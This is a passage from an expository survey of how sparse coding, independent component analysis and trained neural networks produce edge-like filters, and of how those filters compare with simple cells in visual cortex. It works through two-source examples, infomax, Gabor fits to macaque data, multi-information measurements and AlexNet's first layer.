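Bending also helps to explain why each function covers only a limited range of frequencies. In Olshausen and Field's account, a straight edge aligns the phases of its gratings at all frequencies, so a function could in principle use all of them. With an irregular contour, the position and orientation of the energy shift gradually from one frequency band to the next, so the phases line up only over a limited range. A function spanning about one to two octaves captures this alignment best.

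### Two sparse sources

A case with only two sources shows how sparsity removes the freedom to rotate that whitening leaves. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be independent. Each is 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is +√10 or −√10 with equal probability. Both have mean 0, variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and excess kurtosis 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. They could stand for the strengths of two different edges. Rotating them by 45 degrees (with a harmless reflection) gives

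$$y_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new variables also have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *s*₁ and *s*₂, which is zero, so the covariance matrix is unchanged.

The kurtosis does change. As Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain, the quantity *E*[*y*⁴] − 3(*E*[*y*²])² is additive for independent variables. Multiplying a variable by a constant *c* multiplies it by *c*⁴. Each source enters *y*₁ with a weight of 1/√2, whose fourth power is 1/4, so the kurtosis of *y*₁ is 7/4 + 7/4 = 3.5. For a rotation by any angle θ it is

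$$\kappa(\theta)=7\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

This is largest at 0 and 90 degrees, where the rotated axes line up with the original sources, and smallest at 45 degrees. For Gaussian sources the 7 would be 0, and the value would be the same at every angle.

Both sources are silent with probability 0.81, and *y*₁ is then 0. Exactly one is active with probability 0.18, and *y*₁ is then ±√5. Both are active with probability 0.01, and they then cancel half the time and give ±√20 otherwise. The following comparison uses these probabilities.

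| Quantity | Original sources | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each variable | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 7 | 3.5 |
| Probability that a variable is zero | 0.90 | 0.815 |
| Average absolute value | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of each variable | 0.57 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Information the two variables share | 0 bits | 0.68 bits |

The average absolute value matters because Olshausen and Field penalise |*x*| instead of maximising kurtosis. This penalty is about a third higher on the rotated axes, so minimising it would also select the original ones. Sparsity and independence go together here because rotation raises the entropy of the individual variables but leaves the joint entropy at 1.14 bits, so the increase is all shared information. Although *y*₁ and *y*₂ are uncorrelated, they are far from independent, since the probability that *y*₂ is nonzero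 is 97 per cent when *y*₁ is nonzero, compared with 18.5 per cent overall.

Hyvärinen and Oja give a more general reason based on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian direction in the data should be one of the sources. The method still works if one source is Gaussian, but not if several are. It also assumes that the data are a mixture of independent sources, which is true by construction here but may not be true of photographs.

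### Basis functions and the filters that compute their coefficients

When there are exactly as many linearly independent basis functions as pixels, each patch has one exact set of coefficients, and a fixed set of linear filters can compute it. Write the basis functions as the columns of a matrix *A*. A patch is **p** = *A***a**, so the coefficients are **a** = *W***p** with *W* = *A*⁻¹, and each row of *W* is a filter. For example, take two pixels and the basis functions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8):

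$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter for the basis function (1, 0) is (1, −0.75). The negative weight makes its response to the other basis function, (0.6, 0.8), zero, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Each filter gives 1 for its own basis function and 0 for every other, so its shape depends on the whole set. Filters and basis functions are identical only when the basis functions are perpendicular and have length 1.

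Olshausen and Field's model generally has no such matrix of filters, because competition and the penalty also influence the coefficients. To compare their units with neurons, they measured each unit's response to single bright pixels. The resulting receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions but were slightly smaller, because the sparsity penalty makes each unit more selective.

The difference grows when the code is overcomplete, meaning it has more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of coefficients can then reproduce the same image. According to *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field's longer account of the model, the sparsity penalty activates only the functions needed for a given image, so responses are no longer a linear function of the image.

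An overcomplete code can make a unit's response nonlinear, even with only two pixels and three basis functions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the reconstruction is exact and each coefficient *x* adds a penalty of |*x*|. The first function has a coefficient of 1 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for the image (0, 1). If its response were linear, its coefficient for their sum, (1, 1), would be 1. But the diagonal function alone can represent (1, 1) with a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for the other two together, so the first function's coefficient is 0. The 1997 paper proposes this kind of interaction as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities of simple cells. Sparse autoencoders, which are used more recently to analyse neural network activations, often have overcomplete codes too.

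A first-layer unit in a classifier computes one dot product and does not compete with its neighbours in this way. Its weights are therefore comparable to a row of *W*, but comparing them with a basis function requires more care.

### Independent component analysis

In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) optimised for statistical independence instead of sparsity. Their network applies a square matrix of filters to each patch, **u** = *W***p**, and then passes each filter output *u*ᵢ through an S-shaped function *g* to give a value *y*ᵢ = *g*(*u*ᵢ) between 0 and 1. The infomax objective is to maximise the joint entropy of these values.

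Entropy over a limited range is greatest when all combinations of outputs are equally likely. Each output must then use its whole range evenly and be independent of the others. If *g* is the cumulative distribution of the sources, the network reaches this maximum by recovering them. Laughlin's fly neurons follow the same rule for a single signal, but infomax also has to choose the filters. The entropy to be maximised is

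$$H(\mathbf y)=H(\mathbf p)+\log|\det W|+\sum_i E\big[\log g'(u_i)\big]$$

*H*(**p**) is a property of the images and doesn't depend on *W*. The determinant does the same job as in Atick's objective. Bell and Sejnowski used the logistic function *g*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), for which

$$-\log g'(u)=2\ln\!\big(2\cosh(u/2)\big)$$

This function is roughly quadratic near zero and grows like |*u*| for large |*u*|. Unlike the variance term in Atick's objective, it changes under rotation, so it can favour one set of axes, as sparse coding penalties do.

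The learning rule is

$$\Delta W\propto\big(\mathrm{Id}+(\mathbf 1-2\mathbf y)\,\mathbf u^{\top}\big)W$$

where Id is the identity matrix and **1** is a vector of ones. Learning stops when, on average, the product of 2*y*ᵢ − 1 and *u*ⱼ is zero for every pair of different outputs. Since 2*y*ᵢ − 1 is a squashed version of *u*ᵢ, the condition resembles decorrelation but also involves statistics of higher order than covariance.

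Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 grey patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches and trained 144 filters in 30 passes through the data. Most filters became localised and oriented, but one measured average brightness and some had localised checkerboard patterns. Random starting weights and training without whitening gave qualitatively similar results, although learning was much slower.

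For comparison, they also computed rescaled principal components, which are gratings, and symmetric whitening filters, which are small and centre-surround. The average kurtosis was 10.04 for the independent components, 4.5 for the centre-surround filters and 3.74 for the principal components. All three sets of filters leave the outputs uncorrelated, so covariance cannot account for the difference in photographs, as in the example with two sources.

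The ICA outputs were also closer to independent than those of the other two sets. Bell and Sejnowski compared the joint distribution of pairs of outputs with the distribution they would have if they were independent, and only the ICA outputs reproduced its diamond shape well. This does not prove that the outputs were fully independent, and Olshausen notes that natural images may have no linear code with fully independent coefficients.

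The filters and basis functions also differ in this experiment when applied to the original photographs. The filters are localised, whereas the basis functions extend across the patch and look like ordinary edges with a light side and a dark side. On whitened patches, the two look the same because *W* is close to a rotation.

Roland Baddeley had objected that maximising kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their results partly supported him, because very thin edge detectors dominated the set. Their explanation was that each small filter covers less of the patch, so more are needed to cover all of it. Localisation and orientation therefore follow from the objective more reliably than any particular distribution of filter sizes.

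### When the two methods coincide

Olshausen showed that both methods are approximations to the same statistical problem. Suppose that independent coefficients with a probability density proportional to exp(−β*S*(*a*)) generate each patch through the basis functions, and that Gaussian noise of variance σ_N² is then added. The best basis functions are the ones that make the observed patches most probable:

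$$P(I\mid\phi)=\int P(I\mid a,\phi)\,P(a)\,da$$

The integral runs over every possible set of coefficients and is usually too hard to compute. Sparse coding replaces it with the largest value of the integrand, and finding that value is equivalent to minimising the cost *E* with λ = 2σ_N²β. ICA avoids the difficulty by removing the noise and using exactly as many linearly independent basis functions as there are input dimensions. Only one set of coefficients then fits each patch, and the logarithm of the integral becomes

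$$\log P(I\mid\phi)=\sum_i\log P(u_i)+\log|\det W|,\qquad W=\phi^{-1}$$

This is the infomax objective, apart from the constant *H*(**p**), if the slope *g*′ equals the assumed density of the coefficients. The two methods are therefore exactly equivalent only if the system is square, there is no noise and the S-shaped function matches the sparsity penalty. The determinant also discourages lowering the sparse-coding cost by enlarging the basis functions and shrinking the coefficients, because larger basis functions make det *W* smaller.

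The published experiments did not meet all these conditions. Olshausen and Field allowed some reconstruction error, and their logarithmic penalty corresponds to a Cauchy-type density, which has heavier tails than the logistic density in Bell and Sejnowski's network. Lewicki and Olshausen suggest the noise level and the assumed density as possible reasons why ICA filters had higher spatial frequencies. Image preparation also affected the results. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they obtained localised Gabor-like basis functions at several scales, qualitatively similar to those of sparse coding.

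## Tests of the sparse-coding account against cortex and coding gain, from 1998

Sparse coding and ICA produce some Gabor-like filters, but simple cells vary a great deal, so the models can still get the mixture of shapes wrong. Even if the shapes match, coding efficiency would be a poor explanation for them if oriented filters made a code hardly any more efficient. Later work tested both the match in shapes and the gain in efficiency.

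### ICA filters and macaque cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, ran ICA on a collection of 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from about a hundred consecutive photographs, and they repeated it many times on different parts of the collection. They compared the resulting filters, rather than the basis functions, with other groups' published measurements of macaque V1.

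The filters and the cortical cells had similar distributions of four properties: the range of spatial frequencies each responds to, the range of orientations, the length, and the ratio of length to width. Statistical tests found no significant difference in any of them (p > 0.18 in each case), but the tests were fairly lenient. Photographs of a waterside and of a wood gave visibly different filters, and van Hateren and van der Schaaf counted this variation as uncertainty in the prediction, which makes a match easier to obtain. For length, they compared only the shape of the distribution, because a pixel in a photograph has no fixed size on the retina.

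The ICA filters' preferred spatial frequencies did not match those of simple cells (p < 0.001). Simple cells are tuned to many scales, whereas nearly all the filters had stripes close to the finest that the pixel grid allows. The filters also favoured horizontal and vertical orientations, even when every patch had first been rotated by a random angle, so the grid itself was influencing them. A preliminary analysis of video produced many filters with low spatial frequencies, which were associated with faster movement, so the mismatch in frequency may be partly due to the use of still photographs.

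Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, made a harder comparison. He mapped macaque receptive fields by reverse correlation with rapid sequences of gratings, discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, and fitted Gabor functions to the remaining 70 cells. The fits were good. To compare shapes regardless of position, orientation and size, he measured the envelope in cycles of the grating. In the notation of the Gabor formula above,

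$$n_x=\frac{\sigma}{\lambda},\qquad n_y=\frac{\sigma}{\gamma\lambda}$$

The first number, *n*ₓ, describes the envelope's width across the stripes, which determines how many lobes are visible, and the second describes its length along them. The first also sets the bandwidth, because the gain of a Gabor function falls to half its peak at about *f*₀(1 ± 0.187/*n*ₓ). With *n*ₓ = 0.5, the filter accepts frequencies from 0.63 to 1.37 times *f*₀, or 1.1 octaves. With *n*ₓ = 0.25, it accepts 2.8 octaves. At smaller values, an even-phase filter has essentially one lobe left and becomes a blob that responds to uniform light.

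The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve, from blobs near the origin to elongated fields with several lobes. The ICA filters, supplied by van Hateren's group, clustered at larger values of *n*ₓ. Olshausen's sparse-coding units were more scattered, but the vast majority also had more lobes than the cells. Neither method produced a significant number of blobs. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had found some filters without an orientation, about 30 per cent in their early runs, but excluded them as artefacts of the grid. These filters were only a few pixels wide, unlike the broad, low-frequency blobs of macaque cortex.

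One likely reason ICA did well in 1998 and badly in 2002 is that older experiments often used oriented bars or gratings to find and map cells, which made it easy to miss cells with no preferred orientation. The 1998 study also compared one property at a time, and a model can match the distribution of each property without matching how the properties combine.

The comparison of phases gave a mixed result. Ringach's cells clustered near even and odd symmetry, unlike the cat cells of Jones and Palmer, whose phases were spread evenly. The sharply tuned cells tended to be odd-symmetric, as did the sparse-coding units. Ringach thought it premature to reject the principle behind the models, because their predictions also depend on the choice of photographs, the preprocessing and the algorithm.

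### Limiting the number of active units

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the missing shapes to the penalty. Olshausen and Field had penalised the size of the coefficients. Rehn and Sommer instead penalised the number of coefficients that are not zero:

$$E=\frac12\sum_{x,y}\big[I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\big]^2+\theta N$$

Here *N* is the number of active units and θ is the penalty for each one. The difference from the |*x*| penalty is easiest to see when the basis functions have length 1 and don't overlap. Activating a unit with input *b* lowers the first term by *b*²/2 and adds θ to the penalty, so the unit should be active only if |*b*| > √(2θ), and it then keeps its full value. With θ = 0.31, the value they used for large patches, the threshold is 0.79, so inputs of 0.7 and 1 give 0 and 1. The |*x*| penalty with λ = 0.2 would turn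 the same inputs into 0.5 and 0.8, so both units would stay active.

Finding the best small set of units is a hard combinatorial problem, and Rehn and Sommer used a network that solves it approximately. In one example with 8-by-8-pixel patches, an average of 4.8 of the 192 units were active. They then trained the network on 16-by-16-pixel patches and compared 447 of its receptive fields with 146 macaque fields provided by Ringach. The network produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many lobes. Their distribution was much closer to the macaque one than that of Olshausen and Field's model was. Rehn and Sommer attribute this to each unit helping to code only a small, tightly selected sample of patches, which allows its shape to be more specialised.

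This is a good fit, but only partly a prediction, because the efficiency argument doesn't determine θ. Rehn and Sommer tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose receptive fields best matched the biological data. They tuned the older model in the same way and it still did worse, which counts in favour of the new penalty.

A second difficulty is biological. In Olshausen and Field's learning rule, each connection changes according to the error of the whole reconstruction, which depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse has no obvious access to that information. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, replaced the whole reconstruction with the unit's own contribution:

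$$\Delta\phi_i\propto a_i\Big(I-\sum_j a_j\phi_j\Big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta\phi_i\propto a_i\,(I-a_i\phi_i)$$

The second rule uses only the input to the connection, the unit's output and the connection's current strength. Two other local rules keep the activity sparse and uncorrelated. Each unit adjusts its firing threshold to bring its firing rate towards a target, and inhibitory connections between units adjust until the units' spikes are uncorrelated. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that under these conditions the local rule approximates the non-local one when averaged over several images. Roughly, the other units' terms in the sum matter little because few of those units are active and their activity is unrelated to that of unit *i*.

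They trained 1,536 spiking units on whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An average patch elicited about 75 spikes from the entire network. The receptive fields included small blobs, Gabor-like filters and elongated edge detectors. The fitted shapes covered the range of the macaque data, which is a weaker result than matching how often each shape occurs. The comparison also included only 116 of 250 macaque fields, because the fitting procedure did not converge for the rest.

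Zylberberg and colleagues also mention a model that keeps the |*x*| penalty but has four times as many units as pixels. Judged by eye, it shows the same variety of shapes. So having more units may be enough to produce blobs, without a strict limit on how many are active.

### How far cells depart from the model filters

Receptive-field maps and Gabor fits are one way to compare a model with cortex. Another is to measure how selectively each unit responds to orientation. A common measure is the circular variance. If *r*ₖ is the response to a grating at angle θₖ, it is

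$$V=1-\frac{\big|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\big|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

It is 0 for a cell that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a cell that responds equally to all of them. The factor of 2 makes gratings 180 degrees apart count as the same.

*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* compared several sparse-coding algorithms by this measure. For all of them, the distribution peaked at low values, meaning that most units were sharply tuned. Macaque cells were spread much more evenly between sharp and broad tuning. Changing the penalty made little difference, so the greater variety of shapes in Rehn and Sommer's model does not resolve this mismatch.

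Filters that look alike can also behave differently. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, three networks learned Gabor-like filters from a million patches of natural images. Two were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, one linear and one with a simple nonlinearity. The third was a sparse-coding network, whose units were the most selective for orientation because they also compete with each other. Some macaque cells appear to be more selective than a single weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinearity could be. The autoencoders respond in that simpler way, as does a first-layer unit in a classifier, so a unit whose filter looks like a cell's may not respond like that cell.

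*Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* arranges neurons in a map according to how they respond to gratings and natural scenes. In V1, the neurons that responded better to natural scenes than to gratings ranged from weakly to strongly orientation-selective and preferred either high or low spatial frequencies, whereas the neurons that gratings drove best preferred intermediate ones. A survey based on gratings would therefore give an incomplete picture of the cells most active in natural vision. These results concern responses rather than maps of weights, so they do not test the Gabor formula directly, and mouse cortex may differ from that of primates.

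### How much redundancy oriented filters remove

Even a perfect match in shape would not show that V1 has oriented cells because they are efficient. The strongest evidence against that claim comes from measuring how well ICA achieves its own objective. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, used a quantity called the multi-information:

$$M(\mathbf y)=\sum_i H(y_i)-H(\mathbf y)$$

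Multi-information is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent, and for two outputs it is the shared information in the example above with two sparse sources. The joint entropy of image patches is very hard to estimate, but an invertible set of linear filters changes it only by log|det *W*|. Scaling every set so that |det *W*| = 1 therefore gives them all the same joint entropy. Any difference in multi-information between sets then comes from the separate entropies, which are easy to estimate.

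*Factorial coding of natural images* compared ICA with principal components, centre-surround whitening filters, predictive coding, simple wavelets and a randomly chosen set of whitening filters. The extra gain from ICA was always less than 2 per cent.

Other researchers had reported far larger gains, of about 20 per cent for grey images and more than 100 per cent for colour. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) therefore repeated the measurement in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, using the same colour photographs that had given the largest figure. They used about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels and refined the ICA filters to minimise the multi-information. Random whitening filters reduced it by 4.07 bits per component for the colour patches and 3.13 bits for the grey ones. The table gives the additional reduction from choosing the filters more carefully.

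| Whitening filters | Typical shape | Extra reduction, colour (bits per component) | Extra reduction, grey (bits per component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No regular structure | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric | Centre-surround | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Principal components | Gratings across the patch | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| ICA | Localised and oriented | 0.135 | 0.077 |

ICA ranks first, but its advantage over random whitening is only 3.2 per cent of its total reduction for colour images and 2.4 per cent for grey ones. Larger patches gave similar percentages. When Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the coefficients to a limited precision, ICA did worse than ordinary principal components, which needed up to 1 bit less per component for the same reconstruction error. Principal components are perpendicular, so rounding their coefficients causes less error than rounding those of a skewed set.

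They also tried a model in which the filters' shape makes no difference. The probability it assigns to a whitened patch depends only on the patch's overall strength (its vector length), not its direction. This model has two adjustable parameters, whereas the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000. On new patches, ICA saved 0.16 bits per component over random whitening for colour and 0.09 for grey. The two-parameter model saved 0.28 for colour and 0.29 for grey.

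Variation in contrast helps to explain this result. Suppose that whitened patches are Gaussian, but half of them have a variance of 0.2 and the other half 1.8. The average variance is 1. For any filter of length 1,

$$\kappa=\frac{3\,(0.2^2+1.8^2)}{2}-3=1.92$$

Every filter then has heavy-tailed responses, whether it is a Gabor function or a random pattern, simply because some patches have more contrast than others. The outputs also depend on each other, since a high-contrast patch tends to produce large responses in all the filters. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed this dependence in real ICA outputs by comparing them with outputs that had each been shuffled separately across patches. Random mixtures of the shuffled outputs were close to Gaussian, as expected for independent variables, but the same mixtures of the real outputs had heavy tails.

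Even a small advantage can make a learning algorithm converge on oriented filters, as long as it consistently favours them. If photographs followed the two-parameter model exactly, all rotations of the whitening filters would be equally good, and ICA would not favour Gabor-like ones. ICA reliably finds Gabor-like filters, so photographs must depart from the model in a consistent way. The measurements do weaken the claim that V1 evolved or learned oriented filters because they remove a large amount of redundancy.

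A defender of the efficiency account can question the baseline, because most of the redundancy in raw pixels comes from pairwise correlations, and the retina removes some of these before the signal reaches V1. Lewicki and Olshausen used photographs that had already passed through a similar filter and found an improvement of 15 to 20 per cent over traditional bases. Eichhorn and colleagues object that such filtering makes the pairwise redundancy look too small. Their criticism is fair for questions about vision as a whole, but less so for questions about what cortex adds. Under either baseline, a tenth of a bit per component is a small gain in absolute terms.

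Another reply is that a few bits can matter a lot, since edges depend on statistics beyond covariance. Eichhorn and colleagues accepted that these statistics are important for perception, but doubted that linear ICA captures much of them. Patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural to them than patches from random whitening filters. They expected nonlinear models to do better. In their preliminary results, combining oriented filters with a step that divides each response by the overall activity improved redundancy reduction by about 10 per cent. The division step without oriented filters was only 2 per cent worse.

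Given these numbers, the better defence is to drop redundancy reduction as the goal and keep sparsity. V1 has far more neurons than incoming fibres, so it does not need to compress its input. Field's 1987 argument for Gabor filters did not depend on reducing redundancy, so a small gain in multi-information does not contradict it. Rehn and Sommer found that limiting the number of active units cut the spikes needed to identify an image almost tenfold. But both of the sparse codes they compared have oriented filters, so the saving cannot explain why the filters are oriented.

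### Other algorithms that find the same filters

If neither redundancy reduction nor one particular sparsity penalty is essential, other learning procedures should arrive at similar filters. Coates, Ng and Lee (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, found similar filters with several methods, including K-means, which sorts patches into groups and represents each group by its average. These averages were sharply localised, oriented filters much like those of sparse autoencoders and other networks, but only when the patches had been whitened.

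Saxe and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared several algorithms, again including K-means, with data from cortex. The algorithms reproduced features of receptive fields for more than one of the senses, and changes seen in animals raised with altered sensory input. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse-coding models to six abnormal rearing conditions. All three matched the observed changes about equally well, which supports the idea that cells adapt to the statistics of their input but gives no reason to prefer one algorithm.

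Changes in sparsity during development are also a weak test of the sparse-coding account. Activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animal matures. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that some sparse-coding models also become less sparse as they learn. The ferret result therefore does not necessarily contradict a theory based on increasing sparsity.

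A simple learning rule shows what these methods share. Let a unit with filter **w** respond to a whitened patch with *s* = **w** · **p**, and let the filter move towards the patches that drive it, weighted by some function *f* of the response:

$$\Delta\mathbf w\propto E[\,\mathbf p\,f(s)\,]$$

After each step, the filter is rescaled to length 1. If *f*(*s*) = *s*, the average is *E*[**pp**ᵀ]**w** = **w**, so the filter keeps its starting direction, whatever that is. If *f*(*s*) = *s*³, the rule increases *E*[*s*⁴] and therefore increases kurtosis, as some versions of ICA do. K-means fits the same scheme when all the group averages have equal length. Each patch then joins the group whose average has the largest dot product with it, so *f* is 1 for the winning unit and 0 for the rest. Rehn and Sommer's model approaches this case when it allows only one active unit per patch.

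For this family of methods, localised and oriented filters depend on the non-Gaussian structure of photographs, a nonlinear response to that structure, and whitening or some equivalent that stops the strongest low frequencies from dominating. If whitened patches were Gaussian, rotating them would change none of their statistics, so no choice of *f* could favour an edge. On unwhitened Gaussian patches, the same rule would usually move the filter towards the first principal component, a coarse pattern that covers the patch. Reconstructing the image, making outputs independent and limiting the number of active units are different ways to supply the nonlinearity.

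## Edge and colour filters in trained networks, 2009 to 2014

In the late 2000s, deep networks that learned from photographs without labels were often closely related to sparse coding. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, trained a stack of layers to assign high probability to its training images. Each first-layer unit is either on or off, and its filter's response to a patch determines how likely it is to be on. They trained 24 of these filters, each 10 by 10 pixels, on natural images, and the filters became localised, oriented edge filters.

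Applying 24 filters at every position gives roughly 24 times as many units as pixels, and training such an overcomplete code can produce trivial filters that each copy a single pixel. Lee and colleagues therefore added a term that pushed each unit's average activity towards a small constant. When they removed this term, oriented edges did not appear. The edge filters were therefore expected, because the objective rewarded sparse activity much as Olshausen and Field's had. The filters also depended on the training images, since the same method produced pen strokes when trained on handwritten digits.

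### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using an objective with no sparsity term (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012, reprinted in 2017). The network has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. The first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, or 34,848 weights in total, about 0.06 per cent of the network's parameters. Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride, so neighbouring windows share seven of their eleven columns.

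The last layer gives every class *j* a score *z*ⱼ. If *c* is the correct class, training reduces

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000}e^{z_j}}+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

averaged over the photographs. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a first term of 6.9, and one that gives the correct class a probability of one half has a first term of 0.69. The second term, weight decay, keeps the weights small but has no preference for localised filters. One weight of 1 surrounded by zeros costs as much as 363 weights of 0.052.

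Krizhevsky and colleagues only subtracted the average training image and did not whiten the images, whereas K-means had needed whitened patches to find sharply localised filters. The architecture does contain some relevant structure, since rectification sets negative responses to zero and a later step divides each response by the activity of other units at the same position, but these steps don't specify a pattern for the weights.

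The published picture of the 96 filters nevertheless shows familiar patterns. Many filters are striped patches at various angles, with fine or coarse stripes, and others are soft blobs of colour. AlexNet ran on two processors, and the colour filters ended up mostly on one of them. Some filters fit neither description. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, points out plain grey filters in AlexNet's first layer and calls them dead, meaning they do not respond to any input.

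### What a picture of a filter hides

Weights can be negative and have no natural brightness, so displaying them requires a choice of scale. *filter visualization*, a notebook for the neural-network library Caffe, subtracts the smallest weight in the whole set of filters from every weight and then divides by the largest resulting value. Suppose the weights in a layer run from −0.3 to 0.4. A weight *w* then appears with brightness

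$$b=\frac{w+0.3}{0.7}$$

where 0 is black and 1 is white. A weight of zero has a brightness of 0.43, slightly darker than mid-grey. A perfect Gabor filter with weights between −0.01 and 0.01 has brightnesses between 0.414 and 0.443. On a screen with 256 grey levels, its stripes differ by about seven levels, so the filter looks blank.

A blank tile is therefore weak evidence that a unit is dead. In a network without normalisation between its layers, dividing a unit's weights and bias (a constant added to the response before rectification) by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights on that unit by 100 leaves the output unchanged. The unit's tile would then look blank, even though the unit contributes as much as before. A unit with clear stripes may also be useless, because a strongly negative bias can keep its output at zero, or the next layer may give its output almost no weight. The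 picture doesn't show the bias or the next layer's weights.

Scaling each filter separately makes faint patterns visible, but it amplifies faint noise just as much and removes differences in overall brightness. For example, adding 0.2 to every weight of the 3 by 3 vertical filter from the beginning, whose weights sum to zero, does not change its picture under separate scaling. But the original filter gave zero for a uniform white patch, while the new one gives 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, almost as much as the 1.94 it gives for the vertical edge.

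Subtracting the average image before training adds a smaller complication. If **m** is the average patch at some position, the first layer computes

$$\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf p-\mathbf m)=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf m$$

The filter's response therefore describes how a patch differs from the average, and black pixels enter as negative numbers.

Fleuret's lecture handout *Looking at parameters* shows AlexNet's filters both as separate grey images for red, green and blue and as combined colour images. The combined images are easier to take in, but when a filter compares two colours, they show only the favoured colour. The blue–yellow filter described earlier, for example, looks like a plain blue blob.

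Pictures labelled "AlexNet" don't always show the 2012 network. Fleuret's pictures show 64 filters, as do those in *Lecture 11* by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2024), which cites a version of the network that Krizhevsky described in 2014.

### Zeiler and Fergus revise the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) concluded from such pictures, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, that AlexNet's first layer was badly designed. Its filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but few in between. They also attributed artefacts in the second layer to the first layer's stride of four pixels.

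The artefacts are a form of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart make a fine pattern look like a coarse one. As a filter slides over a grating with a wavelength of 5 pixels, its response before rectification rises and falls once every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the response advances by 4/5 of a cycle between samples, which is indistinguishable from going back by 1/5. The second layer therefore receives the same values as it would from a wave that repeats every five samples, or 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the response advances by only 2/5 of a cycle between samples, and the samples preserve the correct wavelength. To avoid aliasing, the stride has to be less than half the wavelength.

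Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. They also limited each filter's root-mean-square weight to 0.1, scaling down any filter that exceeded it, because a few filters had grown during training until they dominated the layer. They considered this limit crucial in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

The revised layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones. Some of that improvement could come from the display, because one very strong filter makes the others look grey when they share a scale. Zeiler and Fergus also judged the frequency coverage by eye. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, describes reliance on researchers' visual inspection as a major limitation of visualisation methods.

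The revised network was also more accurate. Its five best guesses did not include the correct class for 16.5 per cent of the validation images, compared with 18.1 per cent for Zeiler and Fergus's replication of AlexNet. The error of its single best guess was 38.4 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for the replication. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the first layer, because the revised network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet had omitted so that it could run on two processors.

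Good first-layer filters were also far from sufficient for recognition. Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on the output of individual layers, using 30 training images per class from Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs. Accuracy was 44.8 per cent using the first layer and 85.5 per cent using the seventh.

Their work shows that edge and colour filters appear with more than one filter size and stride, but that the layer's design affects which frequencies the filters cover and how many develop a visible pattern.

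### Copying layers from one network to another

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that edge and colour filters had become so common in the first layer that researchers who saw anything else suspected poor training settings or a software bug. That habit could make the convergence look stronger than it is, since a researcher is more likely to retrain a network with odd filters than to publish it.

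Yosinski and colleagues called the first-layer features *general* because they seemed to appear regardless of the photographs or the training objective. Their examples were AlexNet, the unsupervised network of Lee and colleagues, and a variant of ICA. Their training objectives differ, but two of them explicitly favour sparse activity, and Lee and colleagues found no oriented edges without their sparsity term. The examples therefore show that several objectives lead to edges, but they don't establish that every objective does.

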